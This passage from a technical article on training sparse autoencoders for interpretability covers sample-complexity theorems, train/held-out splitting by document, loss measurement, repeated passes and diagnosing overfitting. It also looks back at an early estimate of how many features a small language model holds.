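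The figure of ten is accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. The training-set sizes at which features appeared in the original experiment and in Jermyn's replication correspond to five occurrences in one and 20 in the other. The transitions also lined up less cleanly in models with more hidden dimensions, and Jermyn warned that something else might be involved. Even a feature that occurs often enough to be learnable may not be learned. All 10,000 features passed the threshold together, but the toy model learned only five because it had no room for more.

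The toy features were also equally strong and free of added noise. For a noisier case, the earlier formula for a latent's tilt gives a separate estimate. If the noise has $\rho$ times the squared length of the feature, reaching a cosine of $c$ with the true direction takes

$$n = \rho\,\frac{c^2}{1-c^2}$$

firings. Take an SAE with an unexplained variance of 0.16 and 32 equally strong features on each activation. Each feature accounts for $0.84/32 \approx 0.026$ of the variance, so $\rho$ is about 6 and a cosine of 0.95 takes about 56 firings. At 5 million activations, that raises the limit from 2 in a million to about 11 in a million, and weaker features need more.

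Both estimates assume that occurrences are independent. Even then, a feature with an expected count of ten has a 46% chance of occurring fewer than ten times, and the expected count must be about 16 for a 95% chance of at least ten occurrences. Real occurrences cluster, and firings within one transcript are far from independent, so in a collection of 300 transcripts it is safer to count transcripts than individual firings. The threshold then becomes ten of the 300 transcripts, or about 3%.

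How activations are sampled affects how independent they are. Bricken and colleagues took 250 tokens from each of 40 million passages and shuffled them. The Gemma run used 5 million activations, a random 1% of a much longer stream. Five million consecutive tokens would come from far fewer documents, perhaps 5,000 of a thousand tokens each, and would provide less independent evidence about rare features.

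A high firing count also does not show that a latent is sound. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested ways to predict which latents would reappear when training was repeated from a different random start. Firing rate alone gave an AUROC of 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Six statistics from a single run together gave 0.87. These SAEs were trained on a billion tokens, so most of their live latents had presumably fired far more than ten times. The result is compatible with a minimum count, but a latent that has passed the minimum may still fail to reappear.

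### Theorems about the gap

Mathematicians studied how many samples dictionary learning needs well before anyone applied SAEs to language models. Some of their theorems bound the gap between training loss and held-out loss. Others give conditions for recovering the true dictionary, which is a much stronger result because two quite different dictionaries can have the same loss.

Vainsencher, Mannor and Bruckstein (2010), in *The Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning*, start from the extreme case of a dictionary as large as the training set, which can store every example. They then bound how far any dictionary's error on new data can exceed its training error. Scale every activation to length 1, and let the absolute values of its coefficients sum to at most $\Lambda$. With probability at least $1 - e^{-t}$, every dictionary of $m$ unit-length directions satisfies

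$$E_{\text{new}} \leq E_{\text{train}} + \sqrt{\frac{md\,\ln(4\Lambda\sqrt{N})}{2N}} + \sqrt{\frac{t}{2N}} + \sqrt{\frac{4}{N}},$$

where $E$ is the average length of the error, not its square. The first square root dominates, and apart from the logarithm it depends only on $md/N$, so doubling the dictionary requires about twice as much data for the same guarantee.

The guarantee is very weak at realistic sizes. With $\Lambda = 10$, the first square root is 3.2 for the Conjecture run and 6.6 for the Gemma run. The guarantee holds trivially for both, because an activation of length 1 can't have an error longer than 1 under the best choice of coefficients, since setting them all to zero gives an error of exactly 1. For Anthropic's run, the first square root is 0.25, so a training error of length 0.4 (an unexplained variance of roughly 0.16) could rise to 0.65 on new data (roughly 0.42). Reducing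 the term to 0.1 for the Gemma dictionary would take about 30 billion activations.

These figures are large because the bound has to hold for every possible dictionary and every distribution of activations. An SAE can have a small gap with much less data. But the theorem assumes the best possible coefficients for each activation, whereas an SAE computes its coefficients with a trained encoder. The encoder can also overfit, and the bound doesn't include that part of the gap.

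Vainsencher and colleagues also prove a bound that shrinks as $1/N$ (up to a logarithm) instead of $1/\sqrt{N}$, but it allows the error on new data to exceed the training error by a constant factor. One of its terms has a multiplier of $480^2$, or 230,400. They value the bound for the general behaviour it describes rather than for its numerical values.

Their theorem for representations with at most $k$ active directions looks closer to a TopK SAE, but it requires the directions to be nearly perpendicular. For any direction in the dictionary, the absolute overlaps with any $k-1$ others must add up to less than 1. Among 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the size of the Gemma dictionary, the 31 largest overlaps with a given direction typically add up to about 2.2, so even random directions would fail this test for $k=32$.

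Gribonval, Jenatton and colleagues (2013), in *Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning and other Matrix Factorizations*, extend the approach to many penalties, including L1. Their bound shrinks as $\sqrt{\log N / N}$, and its size again depends mainly on the number of entries in the dictionary, $md$. They also show that if the bound on the difference between training loss and expected loss is $\eta$, the dictionary with the lowest training loss does at most $2\eta$ worse on new data than the best dictionary of that size. This result covers only the loss, so the learned directions may still differ from those of the best dictionary.

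### Theorems about recovering the true dictionary

A recovery theorem assumes that a true dictionary $D^\circ$ exists and that each activation is a sum of at most $k$ of its directions, perhaps with noise. Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2014), in *Sparse and spurious*, proved that under these assumptions a loss with a squared error and an L1 penalty has, with high probability, a local minimum close to $D^\circ$. Their result allows for noise and for some outliers that do not follow the model. They also collected earlier results, whose sufficient sample sizes differ enormously. The table applies three of the sample-size formulas to the Gemma dictionary, with $d = 2{,}304$ and $m = 16{,}384$.

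| Sufficient sample size, up to a constant | For the Gemma dictionary | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| $m \log(dm)$ | 290,000 | No noise; active coefficients are all $+1$ or $-1$; at most about $d^{1/5} \approx 5$ active directions |
| $m^2 \log m$ | 2.6 billion | No noise; coefficients within fixed limits; at most about $d^{1/9} \approx 2$ active directions |
| $dm^3$ | $10^{16}$ | Noise and outliers allowed; overlaps among directions must be small |

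The 5 million activations of the Gemma run lie between the first two figures, but this doesn't show whether the run had enough data, because the formulas omit constants and none of the three sets of assumptions fits an SAE. Language model activations are noisy and contain far more than five features. The third result also requires the overlaps among any $k$ directions to sum to at most a quarter, which random directions of this number and dimension would also violate. Even if there is a local minimum near the true dictionary, training may not find it, because the same loss can have other minima, including some in which latents store individual activations.

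Gribonval and colleagues note that, when there is noise, reducing the error in the directions to $r$ seems to require a number of samples proportional to $1/r^2$, so halving the error would take four times as much data. This agrees with the tilt formula, in which the noise left in a latent's direction shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

Newer theory specific to SAEs does not give a usable number either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* proves that an SAE trained on a fixed random fraction of the activations will, as the number of activations goes to infinity, learn the same directions as an SAE trained on all of them. The proof assumes that training gets close to the best solution and that all the best solutions share a single dictionary, apart from the order of its entries. That second assumption is a large part of what a researcher would want to establish. The result also applies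 only in the limit, where even a 1% sample is infinite, so it doesn't show how quickly the two SAEs converge. Kumar (2025), in *The Complexity of Learning Sparse Superposed Features with Feedback*, gives explicit counts, but they are counts of judgements about which combinations of features are more alike (about 134 million for 16,384 features), not of activations.

### What happens when researchers vary the amount of data

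Experiments give lower figures than the worst-case theorems, at least for the loss. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs with 46,080 latents on one layer of GPT-2 small, a language model with 768-dimensional activations. They varied the training set from 50,000 to 800,000 samples. Each sample was a passage of 1,024 tokens, so the smallest set contained about 51 million activations:

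| Samples | Activations | Activations per latent | Result for ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 51 million | 1,100 | Clearly insufficient |
| 200,000 | 205 million | 4,400 | Close to the larger sets |
| 400,000 | 410 million | 8,900 | Close to the others |
| 800,000 | 819 million | 17,800 | Little further gain |

Braun and colleagues judged the SAEs by how much GPT-2's predictions worsened with the SAE in place, relative to L0 and to the number of live latents. On those measures, ordinary SAEs needed between 1,100 and 4,400 activations per latent. The requirement changed with the training objective. SAEs trained to preserve the network's predictions instead of its activations kept improving up to 800,000 samples, though by less with each increase. A third version, which also had to preserve the activations of later layers, stopped improving at 400,000 samples.

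For dictionaries trained on the weather model GraphCast, the loss levelled off much later. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* used 40 years of weather data, recorded every six hours at 40,962 points on the globe, which gave 2.39 billion activations of size 512. Validation error reached its plateau only after at least 20 years of data, about 1.2 billion activations, or 73,000 per latent for the largest dictionary, which had 16,384 latents. Weather is similar at neighbouring points and between readings six hours apart, so these activations probably contain much less independent information than the same number drawn from varied text.

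They also measured how much data it took before 90% of the latents were in use, meaning that each had been among the $k$ largest at least once in the last 5 million activations. The amount followed an approximate power law in $k$,

$$N_{90} \approx C_m\,k^{-\alpha},$$

with a different constant $C_m$ for each dictionary size. Sparser SAEs took longer, especially those with many latents. The ratio $Nk/m$ suggests a reason: with a smaller $k$ or a larger $m$, each latent fires less often and so gets fewer chances to learn. The fit may be too optimistic for the sparsest SAEs, because it leaves out any run that never reached 90%. Being in use is also a low bar, since one firing in 5 million activations is enough, and it doesn't show that the latent matches a feature.

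The loss also needs cautious interpretation, because SAEs with similar reconstruction quality can learn different latents. In the Gemma study, the SAE trained on 5 million activations reconstructed nearly as well as one trained on 500 million, but few of its latents closely matched those from the larger run. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) covers a wider range for GPT-2, from about 610 to 610,000 activations per latent, and measures whether latents reappear between runs.

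The GPT-2 and weather results are also hard to read as data requirements because, in single-pass training, fewer activations mean fewer weight updates. The weather researchers acknowledge that a different learning rate might have changed the 20-year figure. Braun and colleagues processed 16 samples per update, so their smallest run had only about 3,100 updates, and if they kept their usual schedule, the learning rate was still rising for the first 1,250. That SAE may have been undertrained as well as short of data. Eight passes over its 50,000 samples would have given it as many updates as the 400,000-sample run, and comparing the two on held-out text would then have shown how much of the difference came from having less data.

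## Splitting the activations and reading the two losses

A comparison on held-out text is useful only if the SAE could not have learned the peculiarities of that text during training. Excluding the held-out activations from training doesn't guarantee this, because the training activations may contain much of the same information.

### Split by document, image or subject

In a language model, an activation depends on all the tokens before it, so activations from one document share context as well as a topic and a style. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, measured how much one part of a document reveals about another. They ran adjacent passages of 32 to 512 tokens through the language model Qwen3.5-9B separately, so that neither could influence the other's activations, and averaged the activations within each passage. A network given only one passage's average predicted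 68% of the variance in the other's. Single activations are noisier than averages, so two individual tokens probably have less in common, but a random split of tokens would still put closely related activations in both the training and held-out sets.

The choice of split can have a large effect on the gap between the two losses. Suppose a researcher has 300 transcripts of 1,000 tokens each and holds out a random tenth of the tokens, so that each transcript has about 900 tokens in training and 100 held out. Suppose also that each transcript's format and writer add a fixed offset to all its activations, and that these offsets make up 10% of the variance. An SAE with 300 spare latents can use one latent to learn each offset, since every offset recurs about 900 times in training. The fraction of variance unexplained then falls by 0.10 on both the training and held-out tokens, and the gap stays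 at zero, although none of these latents would help with a new transcript. If the researcher holds out 30 whole transcripts instead, learning the offsets lowers only the training loss, and the gap is 0.10.

Data should be split by the largest group whose members share something that new data would lack. For text, this is usually the document or conversation, but conversations made from the same prompt template belong together. For medical records it is the patient, and for weather it is a long stretch of time, because readings six hours apart are so similar. For image patches it is at least the whole image. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* splits by image, dividing 10,000 photographs 80:10:10 before extracting 49 activations from each. That gives about 392,000 training activations, or 48 for each of its 8,192 latents. Photographs of the same individual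 aeroplane should also stay on one side of the split.

Even with a careful split, copies can put the same text in both the training and held-out sets, so the researcher should remove them first. Comparing hashes finds exact copies. For near-copies, a common measure is the number of distinct word sequences that two texts share, divided by the number that occur in either. Texts with a high score should count as one document.

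Even after a perfect split by transcript, the held-out part contains copies of training activations if the transcripts share an opening, because identical opening tokens produce identical activations in a model that reads from left to right. If every transcript starts with the same 200-token chat prompt and the average transcript is 1,000 tokens long, a fifth of the held-out activations are exact copies. The loss on the prompt is the same in both parts, so the overall gap between the two losses is only four-fifths of the gap on the rest of the text. Dropping the prompt from both parts solves this.

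### Keep a third part if the second is used for choices

The mean that centres the activations, the factor that scales them and any starting weights taken from data should come from the training part alone. Bricken and colleagues start the offset $b$ at the geometric median of their dataset, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations. Including a few held-out activations in that calculation makes no practical difference when there are billions of activations, but it might with 300 transcripts. Scaling each activation to length 1, as Koriagin and colleagues do, passes no held-out information into training, because the factor depends only on that activation.

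A researcher who tries several settings and keeps the one with the lowest held-out loss needs a third part of the activations for the final measurement. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), which applies SAEs to a transformer that models how diseases develop over people's lives, trained on one part, evaluated checkpoints on a second and reserved the third for its analyses. Stopping training at the lowest validation loss also requires a third part, because the validation part has then been used to choose the checkpoint.

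Choosing the setting with the lowest validation loss makes its loss look better than it is, and this bias can be as large as the gap between training and held-out loss. *Concepts from Representations* lists five learning rates and five sparsity coefficients, or 25 combinations. If 25 settings were equally good and their validation losses differed only by independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the lowest loss would be about 0.02 too low. The noise is usually smaller than this, because all the settings are evaluated on the same validation documents, and a hard document raises every loss together. But the bias grows with the number of settings tested, and automated searches can test hundreds. With 300 transcripts, a reasonable division is 240 for training, 30 for choosing settings and 30 for the final held-out loss.

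### Compute both losses with the same frozen weights

Once the split is fixed, the measurement itself is simple:

1. Save the SAE at several points during training. At each one, freeze the weights, the thresholds and the scaling.
2. Run the frozen SAE over the training part and over the held-out part. If the training part is too large, use a random sample of whole documents from it.
3. Record the squared error alone, without the sparsity penalty or any extra loss term for reviving dead latents.
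4. Divide both errors by the variance of the training part.
5. Record L0 on each part.

Step 1 rules out the running average that a training program prints. Suppose the training loss falls steadily from 0.40 to 0.20 during one pass, and the held-out loss at the end is 0.24. The running average for that pass is 0.30, so the held-out loss appears lower than the training loss, but with the finished weights it is 0.04 higher.

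Using a common variance in step 4 prevents a similar mistake. A squared error of 4 leaves 0.16 of the variance unexplained if the activations have a variance of 25, but 0.20 if they have a variance of 20. Dividing each part's error by its own variance could therefore produce a gap of 0.04 between identical errors. A difference in variance between the parts is useful to know, but it should be reported separately.

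Many programs also change the sparsity during training, which affects the early part of both curves. *TRAIL-UKB* gradually raises the sparsity coefficient from zero. Koriagin and colleagues start their TopK-type SAEs with 128 active latents and reduce the number to 32 over the first tenth of training. Both losses can rise during such a period because the SAE uses fewer latents, so this rise does not indicate overfitting.

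### Compare at matched sparsity

In a ReLU SAE, each latent switches on or off separately, so L0 can change with the data. If L0 is 40 on the training part and 34 on the held-out part, some of the gap between the two losses comes from latents that switch on for training activations but not for similar new ones, which suggests that the encoder has overfitted. If L0 is the same on both parts, the latents that switch on are more likely to be the wrong ones or to point in slightly wrong directions.

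However, equal L0 doesn't rule out memorisation. The 1,000 data-point latents in the earlier example fire only 1,000 times in total across 10,000 training activations, which raises L0 by 0.1.

A TopK SAE can't change its sparsity in this way. Gao and colleagues report that the $k$ latents it keeps are almost always positive, so L0 stays at $k$ on both training and held-out data, and any overfitting has to appear in the reconstruction error.

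BatchTopK needs more care because it selects latents differently during training and afterwards. During training, it keeps the $n \times k$ largest latent values across a batch of $n$ activations (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*). For example, with $k = 2$ and a batch of two activations, the latent values might be 5, 3 and 1 on the first activation and 2.5, 0.5 and 0.2 on the second. The four largest are 5, 3, 2.5 and 1, so the first activation keeps three latents and the second keeps one. The same activation might keep a different number in another batch.

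To remove this dependence at test time, Bussmann and colleagues replace the selection with one fixed threshold for all latents,

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}_{\text{batches}}\big[\text{smallest positive value that survives in the batch}\big].$$

If the smallest surviving value is 1.0 in this batch and 1.4 and 1.2 in two others, then $\tau = 1.2$, and the first activation keeps two latents instead of three. The researcher should estimate $\tau$ on training batches, freeze it and use it for both losses. The SAE then behaves like a JumpReLU SAE, and its L0 can differ between the training and held-out parts.

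A fixed threshold at test time may explain part of the rise in test loss that Klotz and colleagues saw with larger dictionaries on the bird photographs in CUB. The rise affected BatchTopK and Matryoshka, which both select latents across a batch, and Klotz and colleagues describe no such rise for TopK. If they applied a fixed threshold and the latents responded more weakly to new photographs, fewer latents would have passed it, which would have raised the loss. Measuring L0 on the test photographs would show whether fewer latents were active.

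Comparisons between SAEs also need matched sparsity. Bussmann and colleagues point out that researchers can't set L0 directly with JumpReLU, and that earlier work therefore compared SAEs with significantly different sparsity. A fairer method is to train each design with several penalty weights, plot unexplained variance against L0, and compare the curves at the same L0. Choosing the penalty weight by reconstruction error alone, as *Concepts from Representations* does, usually favours the weakest penalty, because a weaker penalty lets the SAE use more latents.

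### Put an interval on the held-out loss

The held-out loss is an estimate from a limited number of documents, and errors on tokens from one document tend to be high or low together. If two tokens from the same document have errors with correlation $\rho$, then $N$ tokens in documents of $n$ tokens each are worth only about

$$\frac{N}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For 30 held-out transcripts of 1,000 tokens and a correlation of 0.1, the 30,000 tokens are worth about 300. An interval that treated them as independent would be ten times too narrow.

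Resampling documents, a form of the bootstrap, gives a more realistic interval. The researcher draws 30 transcripts at random from the 30 held-out ones, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher then computes the loss over all the tokens in the drawn transcripts and repeats the process 10,000 times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of these losses. If the losses of individual transcripts have a standard deviation of 0.05, the interval extends about 0.018 on either side of the estimate, so a gap of 0.02 between the training and held-out losses would be only just detectable. The training loss needs no interval if it is computed over the whole training part, because it is then exact for that part.

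A comparison of two SAEs should use the same transcripts for both in each draw and compute the interval for the difference in their losses. A transcript that is hard for one SAE is usually hard for the other, so much of the variation cancels. Wang and colleagues use 10,000 paired resamples, but they resample individual examples or features instead of documents. Where several examples come from one document, the intervals may be too narrow.

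These intervals account for the random choice of held-out documents but not for randomness in training, such as the starting weights, which only repeated runs can measure. Koriagin and colleagues trained each SAE in their main experiment once, and they count two results as equivalent if their explained variance differs by 0.005 or less. Without repeated runs, they can't tell whether chance alone could produce a difference of that size.

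### When the training log already gives a held-out loss

Single-pass training makes a separate held-out set less necessary. Before update $t$, the weights $\theta_{t-1}$ depend only on batches 1 to $t-1$. If batch $B_t$ is new and independent of those batches, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{B_t}(\theta_{t-1}) \mid \theta_{t-1}\big] = \text{expected loss of } \theta_{t-1} \text{ on new data}.$$

Training programs normally compute the loss on a batch before using that batch to update the weights, so each logged value is a held-out loss for the weights at that moment. One batch gives a noisy estimate. Averaging over many batches reduces the noise but includes losses from earlier weights, so the average is slightly too high while the SAE is still improving.

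The independence condition is easy to miss. Bricken and colleagues shuffled tokens from 40 million passages, so a late batch contained new tokens from passages that the SAE had already partly seen. This hardly matters with so many passages, because no single passage can influence the weights much. With 300 shuffled transcripts, tokens from every transcript would appear in the first few batches, and the fresh-batch loss would be no more informative than the loss from a random split of tokens. Keeping 30 whole transcripts out of the stream avoids this problem.

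With BatchTopK, the logged loss also differs from a proper held-out loss because it uses selection across the batch instead of the fixed threshold. The log doesn't contain the training loss as defined here either, so to find the gap after a single pass, the researcher has to run the finished SAE on the old batches. The gap is usually small but may not be zero, especially if the program restarted dead latents at individual activations near the end of training.

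*Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* describes a curve as validation error in the text but as training loss in the caption. In a single pass over the data, the two should be nearly equal, so the inconsistency hardly affects how to read the curve. With repeated passes, readers could not tell from a curve labelled this way whether the SAE had overfitted.

Wang and colleagues plot training loss and held-out loss for SAEs with 65,536 latents, using the current training batch for the first and a fixed set of 262,144 validation tokens for the second. They also track L0 on validation data. Their 31,250 updates of 32,000 tokens total the one billion tokens in their training set, so they trained on each token only once. Their plot therefore can't show the effect of repetition, though it can show whether the validation text is harder than the training text.

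### What repeated passes do

Early researchers differed on whether to repeat activations during training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues trained on 5 to 50 million activations for one to three passes, and found that larger dictionaries took longer to converge. They used ten passes for one interpretability comparison, with dictionaries only twice as wide as the layer. Also in 2023, Bricken and colleagues advised sampling without replacement and linked repeated passes to dead latents.

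That link is weaker evidence against repetition than it may appear. Bricken and colleagues also name a high learning rate, small batches and too many training steps as causes of dead latents, and they give no figures that separate these from repetition. Extra passes over the data usually mean extra training steps, so their effects are easy to confuse. Later training methods have also made dead latents less common. For example, Gao and colleagues start each latent's encoder weights as a copy of its decoder direction and add a loss term that trains some of the dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error.

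The most direct test of repetition is from November 2026. Koriagin and colleagues fixed the total number of activations that an SAE processed, counting repeats, and varied how many were unique. At a total of 1.28 billion, one SAE might train on 1.28 billion activations once, and another on 10 million activations 128 times. Both made the same number of updates, so training length can't explain any difference between them. The researchers measured explained variance on a million tokens of web text that appeared in none of the training sets.

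For each dictionary, the held-out result improved quickly as the number of unique activations grew, then levelled off. The table gives the smallest set that came within 0.005 of the best result at the 1.28 billion total, with explained variance converted to unexplained variance:

| Latents | Unique activations | Passes | Unique activations per latent | Best unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
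| 16,000 | 20 million | 64 | 1,250 | 0.347 |
| 32,000 | 40 million | 32 | 1,250 | 0.319 |
| 64,000 | 80 million | 16 | 1,250 | 0.297 |
| 128,000 | 160 million | 8 | 1,250 | 0.280 |

Above roughly 1,250 unique activations per latent, repetition was almost as good as new data for reconstruction. Sets half that size fell short of the tolerance, but the tested sizes were too far apart to locate the boundary precisely. The boundary also depends on the data. With 32,000 latents and 640 million activations processed, mathematical text needed 80 million unique activations and Python code needed 40 million. Halving the tolerance raised the requirement for code to 80 million.

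Below the plateau, repetition could not make up for missing data. At the smallest total, 128 million, the researchers compared a million activations seen 128 times with 128 million seen once:

| Latents | Unexplained variance, 1 million unique | Unexplained variance, 128 million unique |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.420 | 0.361 |
| 32,000 | 0.413 | 0.339 |
| 64,000 | 0.414 | 0.335 |

The 64,000-latent SAE in the middle column had about 16 unique activations per latent, close to the 18 in the example with 300 transcripts. Its held-out loss was clearly, but not drastically, worse than with new data. It did no better than the 32,000-latent SAE, which would be expected if the extra latents fitted chance patterns in the sample. But the results include only held-out loss, so the gap between training and held-out loss is unknown, and the extra latents may instead have gone unused.

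Koriagin and colleagues also fitted a formula for the value of repetition. If $U$ unique activations each appear $R$ more times after the first, the set is worth

$$N_{\text{eff}} = U\big[1 + R^*\big(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\big)\big]$$

fresh activations. The formula assumes that the value of each further repeat decays exponentially, at a rate set by $R^*$. Their fitted values correspond to an $R^*$ of about 24 for 16,000 latents and about 8 for 128,000. However many passes the SAE makes, then, one activation is worth at most about 25 fresh ones with the smaller dictionary and 9 with the larger. For 300,000 activations and 16,000 latents, the limit would be about 7.5 million, though this extrapolates well below the smallest set they tested.

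Because $N_{\text{eff}}$ always grows with the number of passes, the formula can predict that another pass will help a little or do nothing, but not that it will cause overfitting and raise the held-out loss. That may be a good approximation for millions of activations, but it is doubtful for very small sets. Using the same training method, Klotz and colleagues found that larger dictionaries raised the test loss on CUB but lowered it on COCO, a more varied image collection. The two collections also differ in content, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repetition.

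An ordinary autoencoder, with no sparsity, provides a clearer picture of what overfitting looks like over time. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, trains one on images of galaxies and reports the loss on all the training and validation images at five points:

| Passes | Training loss | Validation loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00429 | 0.00443 | 0.00014 |
| 5 | 0.00269 | 0.00275 | 0.00006 |
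| 20 | 0.00169 | 0.00184 | 0.00015 |
| 75 | 0.00106 | 0.00148 | 0.00042 |
| 200 | 0.00081 | 0.00157 | 0.00076 |

Between passes 75 and 200, the training loss fell by 24% and the validation loss rose by 6%. Over the same period, the reconstructions of training images gained faint specks in the background, which the textbook interprets as stored details of those images. The gap between the two losses had begun to widen by pass 20, long before the validation loss started to rise.

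### Reading the curves

The next table uses invented numbers to show four ways training can go wrong. Each cell gives the unexplained variance on the training part, then on the held-out part. L0 is 32 throughout.

| Problem | Step 100 | Step 10,000 | Step 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.20 / 0.23 | 0.10 / 0.29 |
| Undertraining | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.33 / 0.34 |
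| Dictionary too small | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.36 / 0.36 | 0.36 / 0.36 |
| Different data in the two parts | 0.80 / 0.90 | 0.24 / 0.33 | 0.20 / 0.29 |

The overfitted SAE and the one with different data both finish with a held-out loss of 0.29, but the early gap between training and held-out loss distinguishes them. An SAE can memorise little in 100 steps, so a gap of 0.10 at that point almost certainly comes from the data. In the overfitted case, the training loss keeps falling while the held-out loss starts to rise, and stopping earlier would have given a better SAE. A held-out loss that stays flat while the training loss falls can also indicate overfitting, because data-point latents that never fire on new activations leave the held-out loss unchanged.

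When the curves are ambiguous, changing one thing and training again is more informative than looking at them longer. The entries below describe the expected effect on the held-out loss, except in the last column, which describes the gap:

| Problem | More steps on the same data | More unique data, equal steps | Twice the latents, equal L0 | Pool both parts and split again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
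| Overfitting | Rises or stays flat | Falls | Rises or stays flat | Gap remains |
| Undertraining | Falls | Little change | May rise until training catches up | Gap stays small |
| Dictionary too small | Little change | Little change | Falls | Gap stays small |
| Different data | Little change | Little change if the new data resembles the training part | Little change | Gap mostly disappears |

Training for more steps on the same data distinguishes undertraining from overfitting, since it lowers the held-out loss only if the SAE is undertrained. The complementary test, which Koriagin and colleagues ran, is to add unique data while keeping the number of steps the same. Increasing steps and unique data together would improve an SAE with either problem, so it wouldn't show which one the SAE has.

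Someone who has no more data can run the second test in reverse. If the first SAE trained on 240 transcripts for 20 passes, they can train a second on 120 of those transcripts for 40 passes. If the second SAE's held-out loss is clearly higher, the amount of unique data is limiting the result, and more transcripts would probably help. If the two held-out losses agree within their interval, more transcripts would do little for reconstruction, although the learned directions can keep changing long after reconstruction levels off.

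**Undertraining or too small a dictionary.** Both losses can flatten while the SAE could still improve, because many programs reduce the learning rate almost to zero by the end of a run. Continuing from the final checkpoint at that learning rate would change almost nothing, so testing for undertraining requires a new run with a longer schedule. The 128,000-latent SAEs of Koriagin and colleagues reached an unexplained variance of 0.289 after 640 million activations and 0.280 after 1.28 billion. They conclude that the 0.289 reflected incomplete training rather than the dictionary's limit.

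If a longer run makes no difference, the next step is to double the number of latents at the same L0. The gain will probably be small, since each doubling in the same experiments lowered the unexplained variance by only 0.02 to 0.03, even with plenty of data. If doubling barely helps and both losses remain high, the cause may be too few active latents or structure that no SAE can express. A run with a larger $k$ would show whether it is the former.

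A gap between the training and held-out losses can come from overfitting or from differences between the two parts of the data. A quick check that needs no training is to compute the average squared distance of each part's activations from the training mean. If the two averages differ by more than resampling documents can explain, the parts contain different data. Equal averages are less conclusive, because two sets of activations can have the same spread in different directions. Pooling the parts, shuffling whole documents and splitting again is slower but more reliable, because it gives both parts the same mixture.

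Pooling fails when the studied network responds differently to the training and held-out parts. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, the image classifier was trained on the same photographs as the SAE. A classifier often makes more confident predictions on images it was trained on, so its activations on new photographs may differ even if the photographs themselves are comparable. Any gap between the two losses could then come from the classifier's overfitting as well as the SAE's. The effect on the loss is tiny in this paper, because the unexplained variance on the test images is only 0.0022 and the gap can't be larger than that. When the effect is larger, taking both parts from images the classifier never trained on avoids the problem.

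## How the choice of loss changes the number of features counted

In December 2022, Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* gave very tentative evidence that a small language model had over 100,000 features. The estimate relied on a method that had worked on artificial data, made by mixing 512 known directions in 256 dimensions. Among SAEs of many sizes trained on this data, those with 512 latents or fewer almost never had dead latents. Dead latents began to appear in larger dictionaries or when the L1 penalty was too strong, so the largest dictionary without dead latents seemed to indicate the number of features.

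On the language model, even a dictionary of 102,400 latents had no dead ones, so the method found no upper limit on the number of features. Taken at face value, this meant more than 400 features for each of the 256 dimensions of the model's main internal state. Such a number is possible, since *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation* (2026) finds that the number of features a layer can store and make readable may grow exponentially with its number of dimensions.

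A reader asked in the comments whether the reported losses were training or test losses. The reader expected activations to be noisy, and thought that fitting the noise "can use many sparse features" unless the data points vastly outnumbered the parameters. One of the researchers replied that the reported losses were training losses, and strongly suspected that too few data points had caused some of the problems. The largest dictionary had only about 146 activations per latent. The reader also proposed an easy control, which was to run the method on data with obviously few features, such as points from a dozen clusters, and see whether it still reported many.

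### Too little data, too little training or too weak a penalty

In early 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge returned to the question in *Minor sparse coding update*, using a much smaller language model whose main internal state had 16 dimensions instead of 256. This model's plots looked much more like those for artificial data. Very tentatively, they put the number of features in one 64-neuron layer between 512 and 1,024, and estimated that about 600 were easy to label. Their slides include handwritten notes on 31 randomly chosen latents. One responds to the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", and another to Greek letters. They marked seven of the 31 as possibly dead or possibly mixing unrelated things.

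Sharkey and colleagues had come to suspect that the earlier SAEs were severely undertrained. In a retrospective added later below the Conjecture report, one of the researchers repeated this suspicion and regretted giving a specific number, because many readers had taken it more seriously than its caveats warranted.

The improvement with the smaller model is consistent with the original problem being either too little data or too little training. A smaller model needs a smaller dictionary, which takes fewer steps to train and gets more activations per latent from the same amount of data. A direct test would have kept the original model and its 15 million activations and trained the autoencoder for longer, while measuring the loss on separate documents.

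The number of dead latents provides some indirect evidence about whether latents each stored a single activation. The Conjecture researchers called a latent dead if it had not fired in the last 3,000 batches of 256 activations, or 768,000 activations, which is about 5% of the stored data. A latent that fired on only one activation would have looked dead about 95% of the time. None of the 102,400 latents looked dead, so nearly all of them must have fired around a dozen times or more in that window, or over 200 times in the whole dataset. They therefore can't each have stored a single activation, though they could have fitted noise in less extreme ways.

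Too little training more easily explains the absence of dead latents. Most latents usually fire often at the start, and the L1 penalty only gradually stops the useless ones from firing, so an SAE stopped early can have no dead latents whatever its size. The report describes the losses as roughly converged, but the learned directions may still have been changing. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, the reconstruction loss of SAEs trained on a small arithmetic transformer levelled off by pass 20, while the learned directions kept becoming more reproducible for over 1,000 passes.

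The retrospective also regrets a choice in the loss itself. The researchers had divided the L1 penalty by the number of latents. With $d$ dimensions, $m$ latents and a penalty coefficient $\alpha$, their loss was

$$\frac{1}{d}\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_i |z_i|.$$

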